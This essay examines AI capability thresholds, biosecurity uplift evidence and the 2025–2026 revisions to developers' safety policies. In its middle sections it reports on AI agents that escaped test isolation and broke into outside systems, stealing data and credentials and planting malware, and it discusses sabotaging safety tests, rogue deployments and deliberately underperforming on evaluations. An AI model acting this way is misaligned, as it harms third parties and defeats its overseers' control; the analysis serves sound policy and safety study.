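*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of transcripts from the trial. The models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models gave more accurate advice on the same kinds of problem. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on some 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio scientists to argue that the simplest path to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too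 much on inexperience as protection.

Better advice should help, but the transcripts can't show how much, because nobody has watched novices follow it. Participants in the internet group could find correct published instructions and still mostly failed, which suggests that better advice may not help much. Only another trial can settle this, and nobody seems to have published one with 2026 models.

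The trial is slow to repeat. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on it, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies apply to every model. Until that happens, the laboratory evidence describes models more than a year old. Respondents to the follow-up survey expected the completion rate with AI to be only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but forecasters have underestimated models before.

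### A chain of five steps

A simple calculation shows how a large gain in knowledge can leave an attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attacker must get through five steps, two that depend on knowledge and three that depend on hands-on work. Without AI, a novice has a 0.3 chance at each knowledge step and a 0.1 chance at each hands-on step:

0.3² × 0.1³ = 0.00009

A model then raises the chance at each knowledge step to 0.9:

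0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00081

The attack is now nine times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still below 1 in 1,000. Even perfect knowledge could only raise the chance to 1 in 1,000, because that is how often a novice gets through the three hands-on steps.

The hands-on steps limit the probability of success but don't change the ratio, because their probabilities appear in both calculations and cancel out. The ratio would still be nine if the chance of success at each hands-on step were one in a million. This model would therefore far exceed a company's threshold if it were set at twofold uplift, but would be more than a factor of 12 below a threshold set at a 1% chance of success.

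The disagreement can also go the other way. For example, a skilled team might have a 0.7 chance of succeeding at each hands-on step, and the model might raise the team's chance at each knowledge step from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.009% | 0.081% | 9 | 0.072 points |
| Skilled team | 22.0% | 27.8% | 1.27 | 5.8 points |

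A twofold threshold would miss the team, although the team's chance of success rises by about 80 times as many percentage points as the novice's. Novices would therefore have to make about 80 times as many attempts as such teams to add the same number of successful attacks. A ratio is most sensitive to gains by people who start with almost no chance of success, and least sensitive to gains by those who are already dangerous. This is a reason to run trials with skilled teams, but METR expects those trials to be much harder to run, because such people are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

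Whether a small probability is acceptable also depends on how severe the harm would be. One novice attempt a year with the model would mean an annual chance of 0.00081. The most lenient limit that Koessler and colleagues cite for an accident that kills 1,000 people is one in a million a year, about 800 times lower. Whether an absolute threshold is the more relaxed kind therefore depends on the number the company picks, which for biological attacks would have to be very small.

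In a survey, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a 25% completion rate with AI and 5% without. Given this fivefold uplift, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. This would follow, for example, if about a third of the present risk came from people whose chances of success AI would multiply by five, while the rest, such as the risk from laboratory accidents, stayed the same. If these forecasters are right, a company that treated a fivefold uplift as a fivefold increase in risk would overestimate the danger by a factor of about two.

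### Other routes and lower barriers

The five-step chain assumes only one way through each step. Anterola and colleagues object that two of the six stages in their model of a biological attack can be completed in several ways, so a single small probability for each understates the risk. If an attacker can try three independent routes at one step, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. With three such routes at two of the hands-on steps, the novice with AI succeeds about 6 times in 1,000, roughly seven times as often as before.

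That increase is probably too large, because the routes are unlikely to be independent. Someone who fails at one for lack of skill will probably struggle with the others, and each extra route takes time and money. The extra routes would also help attackers without AI, so the uplift ratio would still be nine, and an evaluator who looked only at the ratio would not notice the extra routes.

Falling laboratory barriers are a bigger problem for the reassuring side, because they could make the steps that hold attackers back easier. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks that also require software skills, including writing code for laboratory robots. All the agents outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. In three follow-up experiments, a real robot ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected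 sequences.

A person who wanted to exploit this would still need a robot, materials and a way to do everything the robot can't. Some companies now run cloud labs, which are automated laboratories that customers use remotely. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes such services as removing the need for years of hands-on training. Cloud labs also give the company running them a chance to refuse a suspicious order. But NTI warns that automated systems will need built-in safeguards to catch harmful work, since there may be no human present to notice it.

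In the five-step chain, raising the success rate of each hands-on step from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the overall chance of success for the novice with AI from 0.081% to 2.2%, a 27-fold increase. Perfecting the two knowledge steps instead would raise the original 0.081% by less than a quarter. Once models do well on the knowledge steps, further progress on written tests is therefore a poor measure of how the danger is changing. The hands-on steps matter more, but forecasters have no long series of measurements of their success rates to extend.

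Anterola and colleagues encounter this gap when they try to define a minimum threshold for all companies, as they did for cyberattacks. They want the threshold to apply when experts' estimates, combined across stages, show that AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by a factor fixed in advance, such as two. The increase must come mainly from the stages where physical work and practical skill hold attackers back. They treat expert-level performance on the virology test as only a precondition, which models already meet. No existing test that outsiders can repeat covers every stage, and nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates, so they conclude that companies can't yet apply the threshold.

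Their proposal prevents a company from triggering the threshold through better knowledge alone, but it still uses a ratio. If a model doubled the novice's chance of completing a single hands-on step, from 0.1 to 0.2, it would meet a twofold threshold even though the whole attack would still succeed less than twice in 1,000 attempts. Adding a minimum probability would fix this, but someone would first have to estimate how often people complete the hands-on steps today. The internet group in the trial by Hong and colleagues provides a first estimate for the early laboratory work. There is no comparable figure for the later stages.

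## What a crossed threshold does not show

Crossing a capability threshold shows at most that a model has an ability. Even a model that helped novices complete every laboratory step would not cause an epidemic unless somebody wanted one. To conclude that harm has become likely, an analyst also has to know whether people intend the harm, whether they can use the model as it is actually released, whether it helps them more than other tools would, and whether defences keep pace. If the AI system itself is the danger, the analyst needs evidence that it tends to act harmfully. Somebody then has to judge how much risk is too much.

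### What misuse requires

Intent and access largely determine how many attacks people attempt. Evidence about intent could come from foiled plots, court records, criminal forums and the accounts that AI companies close for misuse, but little of it is public. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists found newsworthy.

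Who can use a model's capabilities depends on how it is released. In Anterola and colleagues' loss model, the same cyber-capable AI did over 400 times as much damage when its weights were published as when only vetted users had access. Access to a capability can also widen without any change to the model, because competitors catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Measurements of that gap, such as AISI's four to seven months, indicate how long restricting one model can delay attackers.

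The help a model gives depends on what people could do without it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that bug-finding programs have far outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. An uplift trial is good evidence of this help if its comparison group has the best existing tools, but which tools to include depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release one more model may compare it with models already public, while a government preparing for AI-assisted attacks needs a comparison with no AI at all. If five releases in a row each raise attackers' chance of success by 15%, that chance doubles, even though every company can truthfully report a small effect.

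Defenders can offset the help that AI gives attackers even if they don't prevent it. Suppose a model leads criminals to make 1.5 times as many attempts and doubles their success rate. Losses would triple if defences stayed the same, and defenders would have to stop two thirds of the otherwise successful attacks to cancel the increase. To judge whether they can, an analyst would need to know how quickly organisations fix known flaws and what share of synthetic DNA orders is screened by suppliers. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest looking for gaps in the controls by asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI.

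### Harm as a matter of deployment and defence

Narayanan and Kapoor want analysts to follow the balance between attackers and defenders instead of offensive capability alone. In their main example, phishing, an attacker looks for personal details on social media, picks a target, has a model write a persuasive email, and uses the passwords that victims give away. Only the attacker knows how these steps fit together, so the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest people, but accepting them would help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would control the purchase of materials.

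Kapoor and Narayanan, who call AI a "normal technology", argue that harm to jobs will come slowly because organisations adopt AI slowly. That argument doesn't cover misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works, so for misuse they argue from history. When worms first spread through the internet, attackers were briefly far ahead, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Software makers then improved their browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition this time either, and say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

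This concession exposes a weak point in their case. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a hospital has to find money, train staff and replace old systems. They describe the same slow adoption in the rest of the economy. Their own theory therefore implies that attackers may be ahead for a while after a jump in capability. Their remedy is public investment in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, though they admit that the American government has a poor record of providing it. Even on their view, a capability forecast is useful because it indicates when attackers might gain that lead.

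*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It argues that their policy conclusions may still be right, because slowing down would hold back defenders while adversaries got faster.

Many defenders of thresholds agree that capability isn't the same as harm. They use a crossed threshold only to trigger safeguards, so they have to show that the safeguards are worth having from that point on, not that an attack is likely.

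### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations and defend them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for existing models: the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the test tasks also can't do the dangerous task, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions. For example, certain warning abilities must always appear before the dangerous ones, and early enough for evaluators to catch them.

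A developer may be able to defend the first three assumptions when the danger comes from human attackers. Evaluators can consult experts who understand an attacker's options, and can test a version of the model without safety training, which gives them more help than the public version gives an attacker. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to defend the same assumptions when the danger is an AI acting on its own. Such an AI may find routes that people overlook, succeed by a method that doesn't require the tested skills, or deliberately do badly on the test.

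They would halt development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. Since they think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for autonomous AI, a regulator who applied this rule strictly might have to stop all work on advanced models. Publishing the list of assumptions would be much less disruptive. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible "Validity Case", in which the evidence required depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are.

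Evaluators can state their assumptions without justifying them. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed five key assumptions, but readers had only OpenAI's unverified assurance that they were true.

All ten of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions guard against overlooking a danger. None is about whether anyone would attempt the harm or whether defences would stop them. This suits their purpose of testing developers' claims of safety. Someone who warns that models will cause a catastrophe by a certain date should also have to state their assumptions about attempts and defences.

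### Dangers below the threshold

METR offered reassurance about AI takeover because agents could neither speed up research tenfold nor replicate without human support. But in the same evaluation, it warned that an AI with neither ability might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging work at an AI company or another institution that relies heavily on agents. Undetected sabotage could make a later takeover harder to prevent. An agent that already works on a company's code wouldn't need to rent its own servers and might only have to put a subtle mistake into a safety test.

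A capability threshold covers only what harm AI agents could do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would succeed despite the safeguards). For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between February and March 2026, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

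METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, though METR expected that to change substantially in the following months. The companies could redact information or withdraw without METR telling the public, so the absence of a worse finding is only limited reassurance.

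### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents were looking for the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

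Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own evaluations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, report that an error had given Claude internet access in a few cases, and that Claude attacked real organisations, mistakenly believing they were part of the test. It stole a database from one and used malware to steal credentials from another. Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, also after a configuration error. On a single day in August, AISI and OpenAI revealed more escapes. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, describes one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website.

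The published threshold closest to these events is OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the Hugging Face breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached it. The breach did require serious skill, since the models found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. But a model with the same skill would be at the same level even if it stayed inside its test, and a much less skilled model could enter an outside system if someone left it connected to the internet. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that Irregular, the firm that ran Meta's evaluation, said the incident in that evaluation involved neither an escape nor a sophisticated attack.

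Both the models' behaviour and the barriers around them failed. OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The companies' capability thresholds for cyberattacks do not depend on whether a model stays within its task, but models differ in this. IBM mentions that Anthropic's latest model stopped pursuing its target once it recognised that it had reached the real internet. A company could therefore build a more skilled model that caused fewer incidents of this kind.

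Release conditions did not prevent the Hugging Face breach either, because the main model involved had not been released. Anterola and colleagues had estimated that a model used only inside a company would add less than $10 million a year in losses, but they were considering what human criminals would do with it.

IBM's experts object that the conditions were unusual, because researchers had given the models offensive goals and weakened their safeguards. The results therefore don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary office work. But evaluators create such conditions on purpose, because they can't measure a model's full ability while it refuses to attack anything, so testing whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold can itself be dangerous.

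Finding out whether a model tends to act harmfully requires a different kind of evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to look for the training runs that produced this behavior and check whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

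The incidents also partly test what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. They called a catastrophe from such systems speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They thought a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks first, and its developers would redesign it long before giving it important ones.

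The early failures did occur at OpenAI, but the redesign did not follow in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The damage was far from catastrophic, so their main claim could still be right, but developers can't count on noticing every warning.

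### How little a quiet year proves

Suppose 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the risk for that year at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched top virologists early. Someone who thinks the two figures equally likely to be right can use the quiet year to update. Its probability is 99.7% if the lower figure is right and 98.5% if the higher one is, so the odds in favour of the higher figure change by this factor:

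0.985 ÷ 0.997 = 0.988

The odds fall by about 1%, which lowers the person's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 49.7%. If the yearly risk stayed the same, it would take 57 quiet years in a row to halve the odds, while a single epidemic would multiply them by five.

A year without an attack counts heavily against bolder warnings. If a forecaster put the chance of an attack this year at 90% and a sceptic put it at 10%, a year without one would cut the odds favouring the forecaster over the sceptic to a ninth of what they were.

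These calculations assume that people would notice an attack. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but the company found them only in July, when the news from OpenAI prompted it to look. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had relied on an AI agent to search the records. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official quoted by Gallagher and colleagues, says nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is. In the example, if people recognised only half of all attacks, a year without a known attack would lower the odds by only 0.6%. People would almost certainly notice an epidemic, but investigators might not discover that somebody had caused it.

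Minor incidents are more informative because there are more of them. If the higher risk estimate implied ten failed or small attacks a year and the lower one implied two, a single year's count would usually show which was right. This would require companies to report such incidents consistently, but OpenAI told ITPro there is no clear standard yet for reporting misaligned behaviour.

### When preparation is cheap

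Governments may have to act before such evidence arrives. One argument for doing so is that preparing is cheap while being wrong is catastrophic, so that even a doubtful threshold justifies action. A measure is worth its cost, in terms of expected harm, if:

C < p · r · H

Here C is the yearly cost of the measure, p is the yearly probability of the disaster without it, r is the share of that probability the measure removes, and H is the harm the disaster would do. Suppose an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage and a measure would prevent one in five such epidemics. The table shows how high the yearly risk would have to be to justify the measure at three different prices.

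| Yearly cost | Risk at which it breaks even | Worth it at 0.3%? | Worth it at 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.05% | yes | yes |
| $2 billion | 1% | no | yes |
| $50 billion | 25% | no | no |

The argument works for the cheapest measure because people whose estimates of the risk differ fivefold can still agree to pay for it. At $2 billion, the decision depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. At $50 billion, the possible catastrophe is just as terrible, but on these figures only someone who expected one about every four years could justify the cost.

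Burdensome measures can also do harm, which makes r smaller or even negative. Gallagher and colleagues report that after the July breach, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse and repair the damage because it couldn't rely on an American one. Tighter restrictions on powerful models might leave more victims in that position.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this one because there is no record of similar past events, and no precise model, from which to derive the probability of an AI catastrophe. They prefer measures that would help whoever turns out to be right about AI, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these are cheap, so people who fear a catastrophe have reason to support them too. The disagreement is mainly about licences, bans on open-weight models and other ways of limiting who can have powerful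 AI.

For these, Kapoor and Narayanan would demand stronger justification the more a measure acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard voluntary testing before release as relatively mild, and think it could help by giving defenders time. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still makes assumptions about it. If it rejects the $100 million measure in the table, it acts as though the yearly risk were below 0.05% or the measure wouldn't work.

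Some people would put H far above $1 trillion, because human extinction would also prevent all future lives. A large enough H seems to justify almost any cost, and even contradictory measures, such as halting AI development for fear of losing control and speeding it up to build defences.

Better evidence could narrow the estimates of p and r, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Surveys can show what the public tolerates, and limits in other industries show what governments have tolerated, though these differ enormously. Two people who agree that the risk is 0.3% a year may still disagree about whether to restrict a model that millions use harmlessly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The people exposed to the risk could object that they never agreed to it.

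## How thresholds change when models come near them

A projected crossing date is useful only if the threshold doesn't change before models reach it. In 2025 and 2026, developers' thresholds changed in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic applied safeguards before they had established that a model had crossed a threshold, which in practice lowered the threshold. Anthropic also issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and several of the changes made a threshold harder to cross or weakened what the policy required once it was crossed.

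### Safeguards without a confirmed crossing

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer, and treated it as High for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but OpenAI activated the safeguards anyway. NTI praised the decision as an example for other developers. Anthropic had done much the same in May 2025, when it put biology safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

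This is precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI later did the same for cyberattacks, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It extended this precaution to a general-purpose model for the first time in March (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026) and to its Instant series in May (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026).

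Precautionary activation changes the question that evaluators have to answer. Under the ordinary rule, safeguards start when the best estimate of a model's ability reaches the threshold. Under the precautionary rule, they start when the upper limit of the estimate reaches it. If the indicator grows exponentially and its error bars keep the same proportions, the safeguards arrive earlier by this amount:

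time gained = doubling time × log₂(upper limit ÷ best estimate)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's best estimate of the time horizon was 12 hours and the upper limit was 66 hours, which is 5.5 times as long, or about two and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, a precautionary rule based on the upper limit would start safeguards about ten months earlier than a rule based on the best estimate. If a better test brought the upper limit down to 1.5 times the best estimate, the difference would shrink to just over two months. When safeguards start therefore depends on the quality of the test as well as on the model. A forecast of when a cautious company will add safeguards should extrapolate the upper limit, since extrapolating the best estimate gives too late a date.

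Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview show why a developer may be unable to rule out a capability. The CB-1 threshold concerns models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For each test, Anthropic had named a result it would consider notable.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | median of 2 | 2 |
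| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (experts' average) | 0.574 |
| Critical errors in laboratory plans written with the model, out of 18 | fewer than 1.8 | 4.3 |

The model passed the first three marks and missed the fourth by a wide margin, although the people writing the plans were biologists with doctoral-level training. Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed CB-1, and it applied the safeguards. It had first applied them to Opus 4 almost a year earlier.

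Anthropic says that once it has the safeguards for a threshold in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed it. This saves effort for decisions that still depend on the answer, but the question may never be settled, and nobody records the date of the crossing. Without that date, a forecast that models would reach the CB-1 threshold in 2026 can't be shown to be right or wrong.

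Anthropic applied a different standard of proof to automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. For Mythos Preview, it had a direct sign of acceleration. Progress on its capability index had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts split the trend, and the threshold was a factor of two. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed it, "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its most direct reason was that human researchers had produced the gains it could identify without significant AI help. Anthropic acknowledged that this was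 also the reason it could least substantiate in public.

That conclusion may well have been right. But under a rule of "apply the safeguards unless we can rule it out", this evidence would probably have triggered them. The rules may differ because some safeguards are harder to put in place than others. A developer can add filters for biology questions to a finished product or write a sabotage report in a few weeks. The measures attached to the research threshold include unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which no company can put in place quickly as a precaution.

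### What Anthropic rewrote

Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a threshold. The old text, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, described models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, and said the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 (2026) has no cyber category. Its change log calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate summary, but doesn't mention the removal.

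Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. On the same day, according to Anthropic's documentation, the company made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally, the model that would show "a striking leap" in cyber capabilities. Anthropic gave up on defining a cyber threshold just as it was acquiring the best evidence so far for where to put one, and version 3.4, from July, still has none. The timing doesn't show that the model influenced the rewrite, which must have taken much longer than a day. The old category also required no safeguards, so keeping it would not have restricted Anthropic.

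The same rewrite replaced the pledge to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then has to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

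The most likely situation seems to lie between these, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case. Even the two conditions it does name depend on what rivals are doing in private, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. In April it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but any company could already do that.

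Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, though the policy only described what it intended to do.

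Anthropic worded its threshold for automated research three ways in under five months. In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. Later that month, it published a survey in which its technical staff put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI. If doubling productivity had counted, that estimate would have been well past the threshold. The clarification is still fair, because the February wording was about progress, and Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

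The July change is more debatable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) excludes cases where AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows. For example, if chip shortages would have halved the pace of progress and AI systems doing research brought it back to its old level, AI would have doubled the pace without the company crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that the two effects may keep cancelling out, so this case need not be the start of a runaway acceleration. That is a good reason if the threshold exists to detect a runaway, but a weaker one if the concern is that people no longer understand how their models came about, since AI would be doing much of the research either way. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

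The remaining change concerns CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In the documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" this model and many others already met the threshold, because they make almost any scientist more productive. It said this reading did not match the risk it was worried about and it would probably revise the text. It expressed doubts only about CB-2 and did not change the wording of CB-1.

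The new wording requires that a model enable a well-funded team to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is a much higher bar for the model. But Anthropic reduced the severity of harm required, from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. It also suggested comparing each model against a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so that successive small improvements add up.

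### One month, two companies

In April 2026, cyberattack ability had different consequences under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks, so its framework required safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at least as capable in AISI's tests, but it triggered no cyber commitment because Anthropic hadn't made one.

Yet Anthropic released its model more cautiously. It gave access only to vetted partners, to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and stated in a footnote that its policy had not required this restriction. It also monitored use with classifiers that sort requests into three groups: those with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing computer worms; those with some innocent uses but serious potential for harm, such as developing exploits; and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers did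 not block any requests, because the partners needed these abilities for defence. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the first group and, in most cases, the second. In September it released a newer model in two versions with different levels of safeguards, as it had with some earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, as having additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

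So a company can act carefully without a threshold, and a forecast of when its models will cross one may be of little help in predicting when the company will restrict them. But outsiders could not have predicted Anthropic's decision from its rules, and Anthropic could reverse it without changing its policy. OpenAI had kept the same wording for its threshold since April 2025, while its models approached and then reached that threshold. The wording is vague, but OpenAI applied it even though that meant extra work and a more restricted product.

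### Learning or giving way

Anthropic presents its threshold revisions as learning. Whoever writes a threshold years ahead has to guess what a dangerous model will look like, and can see what the guess got wrong only when a real model gets close. For example, "significantly help" no longer singles out dangerous models once models significantly help most people with most tasks. A less charitable reading is that a company with a valuable new model and rivals close behind will usually find a reason to say the threshold was wrong.

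A few signs help separate the two. A company that is learning has no reason to hide a change, so it should record the change with a date and explain it. Ideally, it should also make the change before it knows which models the new rule will affect. The table applies these signs to Anthropic's main revisions. The first came in May 2025, the month Anthropic first used its stronger security standard. The company decided that this standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that attackers are more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing one.

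| Change | In the dated log | Reason given | Made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against insiders narrowed, May 2025 | yes | yes | no, same month as first use |
| Cyber category removed, February 2026 | no | not in the log | no, model in use the same day |
| Pledge to pause replaced, February 2026 | only as part of the rewrite | yes | yes, by Anthropic's account |
| Research threshold redefined, April and July 2026 | yes | yes | no |
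| Novel-weapons threshold rewritten, May 2026 | yes | yes | no |

Both readings predict changes when a model is near a threshold, so the last column does little to show which is right. The direction of a change might be better evidence. Honest corrections should sometimes make a rule stricter, while commercial pressure would only loosen it. The first four changes all loosened rules, and the fifth loosened some and tightened others. If corrections were equally likely to go in either direction, the first four would all loosen rules by chance one time in 16. But this count leaves out changes that tightened rules, such as the new threshold for helping state weapons programmes that Anthropic added in March 2025 and the regular risk reports that came with version 3.0. And if companies set their first thresholds low to be safe, most honest corrections will raise them.

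A company helps its case more by showing how its current model would have fared under the old wording. Anthropic did this for CB-2 when it admitted that the threshold, read literally, would count as crossed. That makes the rewrite look like learning, although Anthropic had already judged Mythos Preview by the meaning it intended and corrected the text only the following month. Removing the cyber category is the hardest change to defend because it shows none of the three signs. For the pledge to pause, the two readings don't really conflict, because Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason.

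Most other developers give outsiders even less information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies in December 2025 on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a policy that predated its version 3.0. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The scores cover what companies had written, which may differ from what they do.

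The researchers found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that readers can't tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company publishes no change log. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a company had stated that it would accept, for example, a one in 100,000 chance per year of a certain disaster, readers could ask whether a rewritten threshold still kept the risk below that figure. Without such a figure, they can only compare the old wording with the new. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and the researchers warn that this could allow standards to fall across the whole industry.

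### What the law holds in place

Laws now refer to these policies, which limits how freely a company can change them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, including risk from models used only internally. A developer that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the SaferAI researchers, who add that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to send the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The framework must include a risk tier that the developer's models have not yet reached, so a signatory whose model reaches its top tier has to define another. Anthropic had made a similar promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models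 at the current one. It dropped that promise in March 2025 on the grounds that capabilities do not "naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

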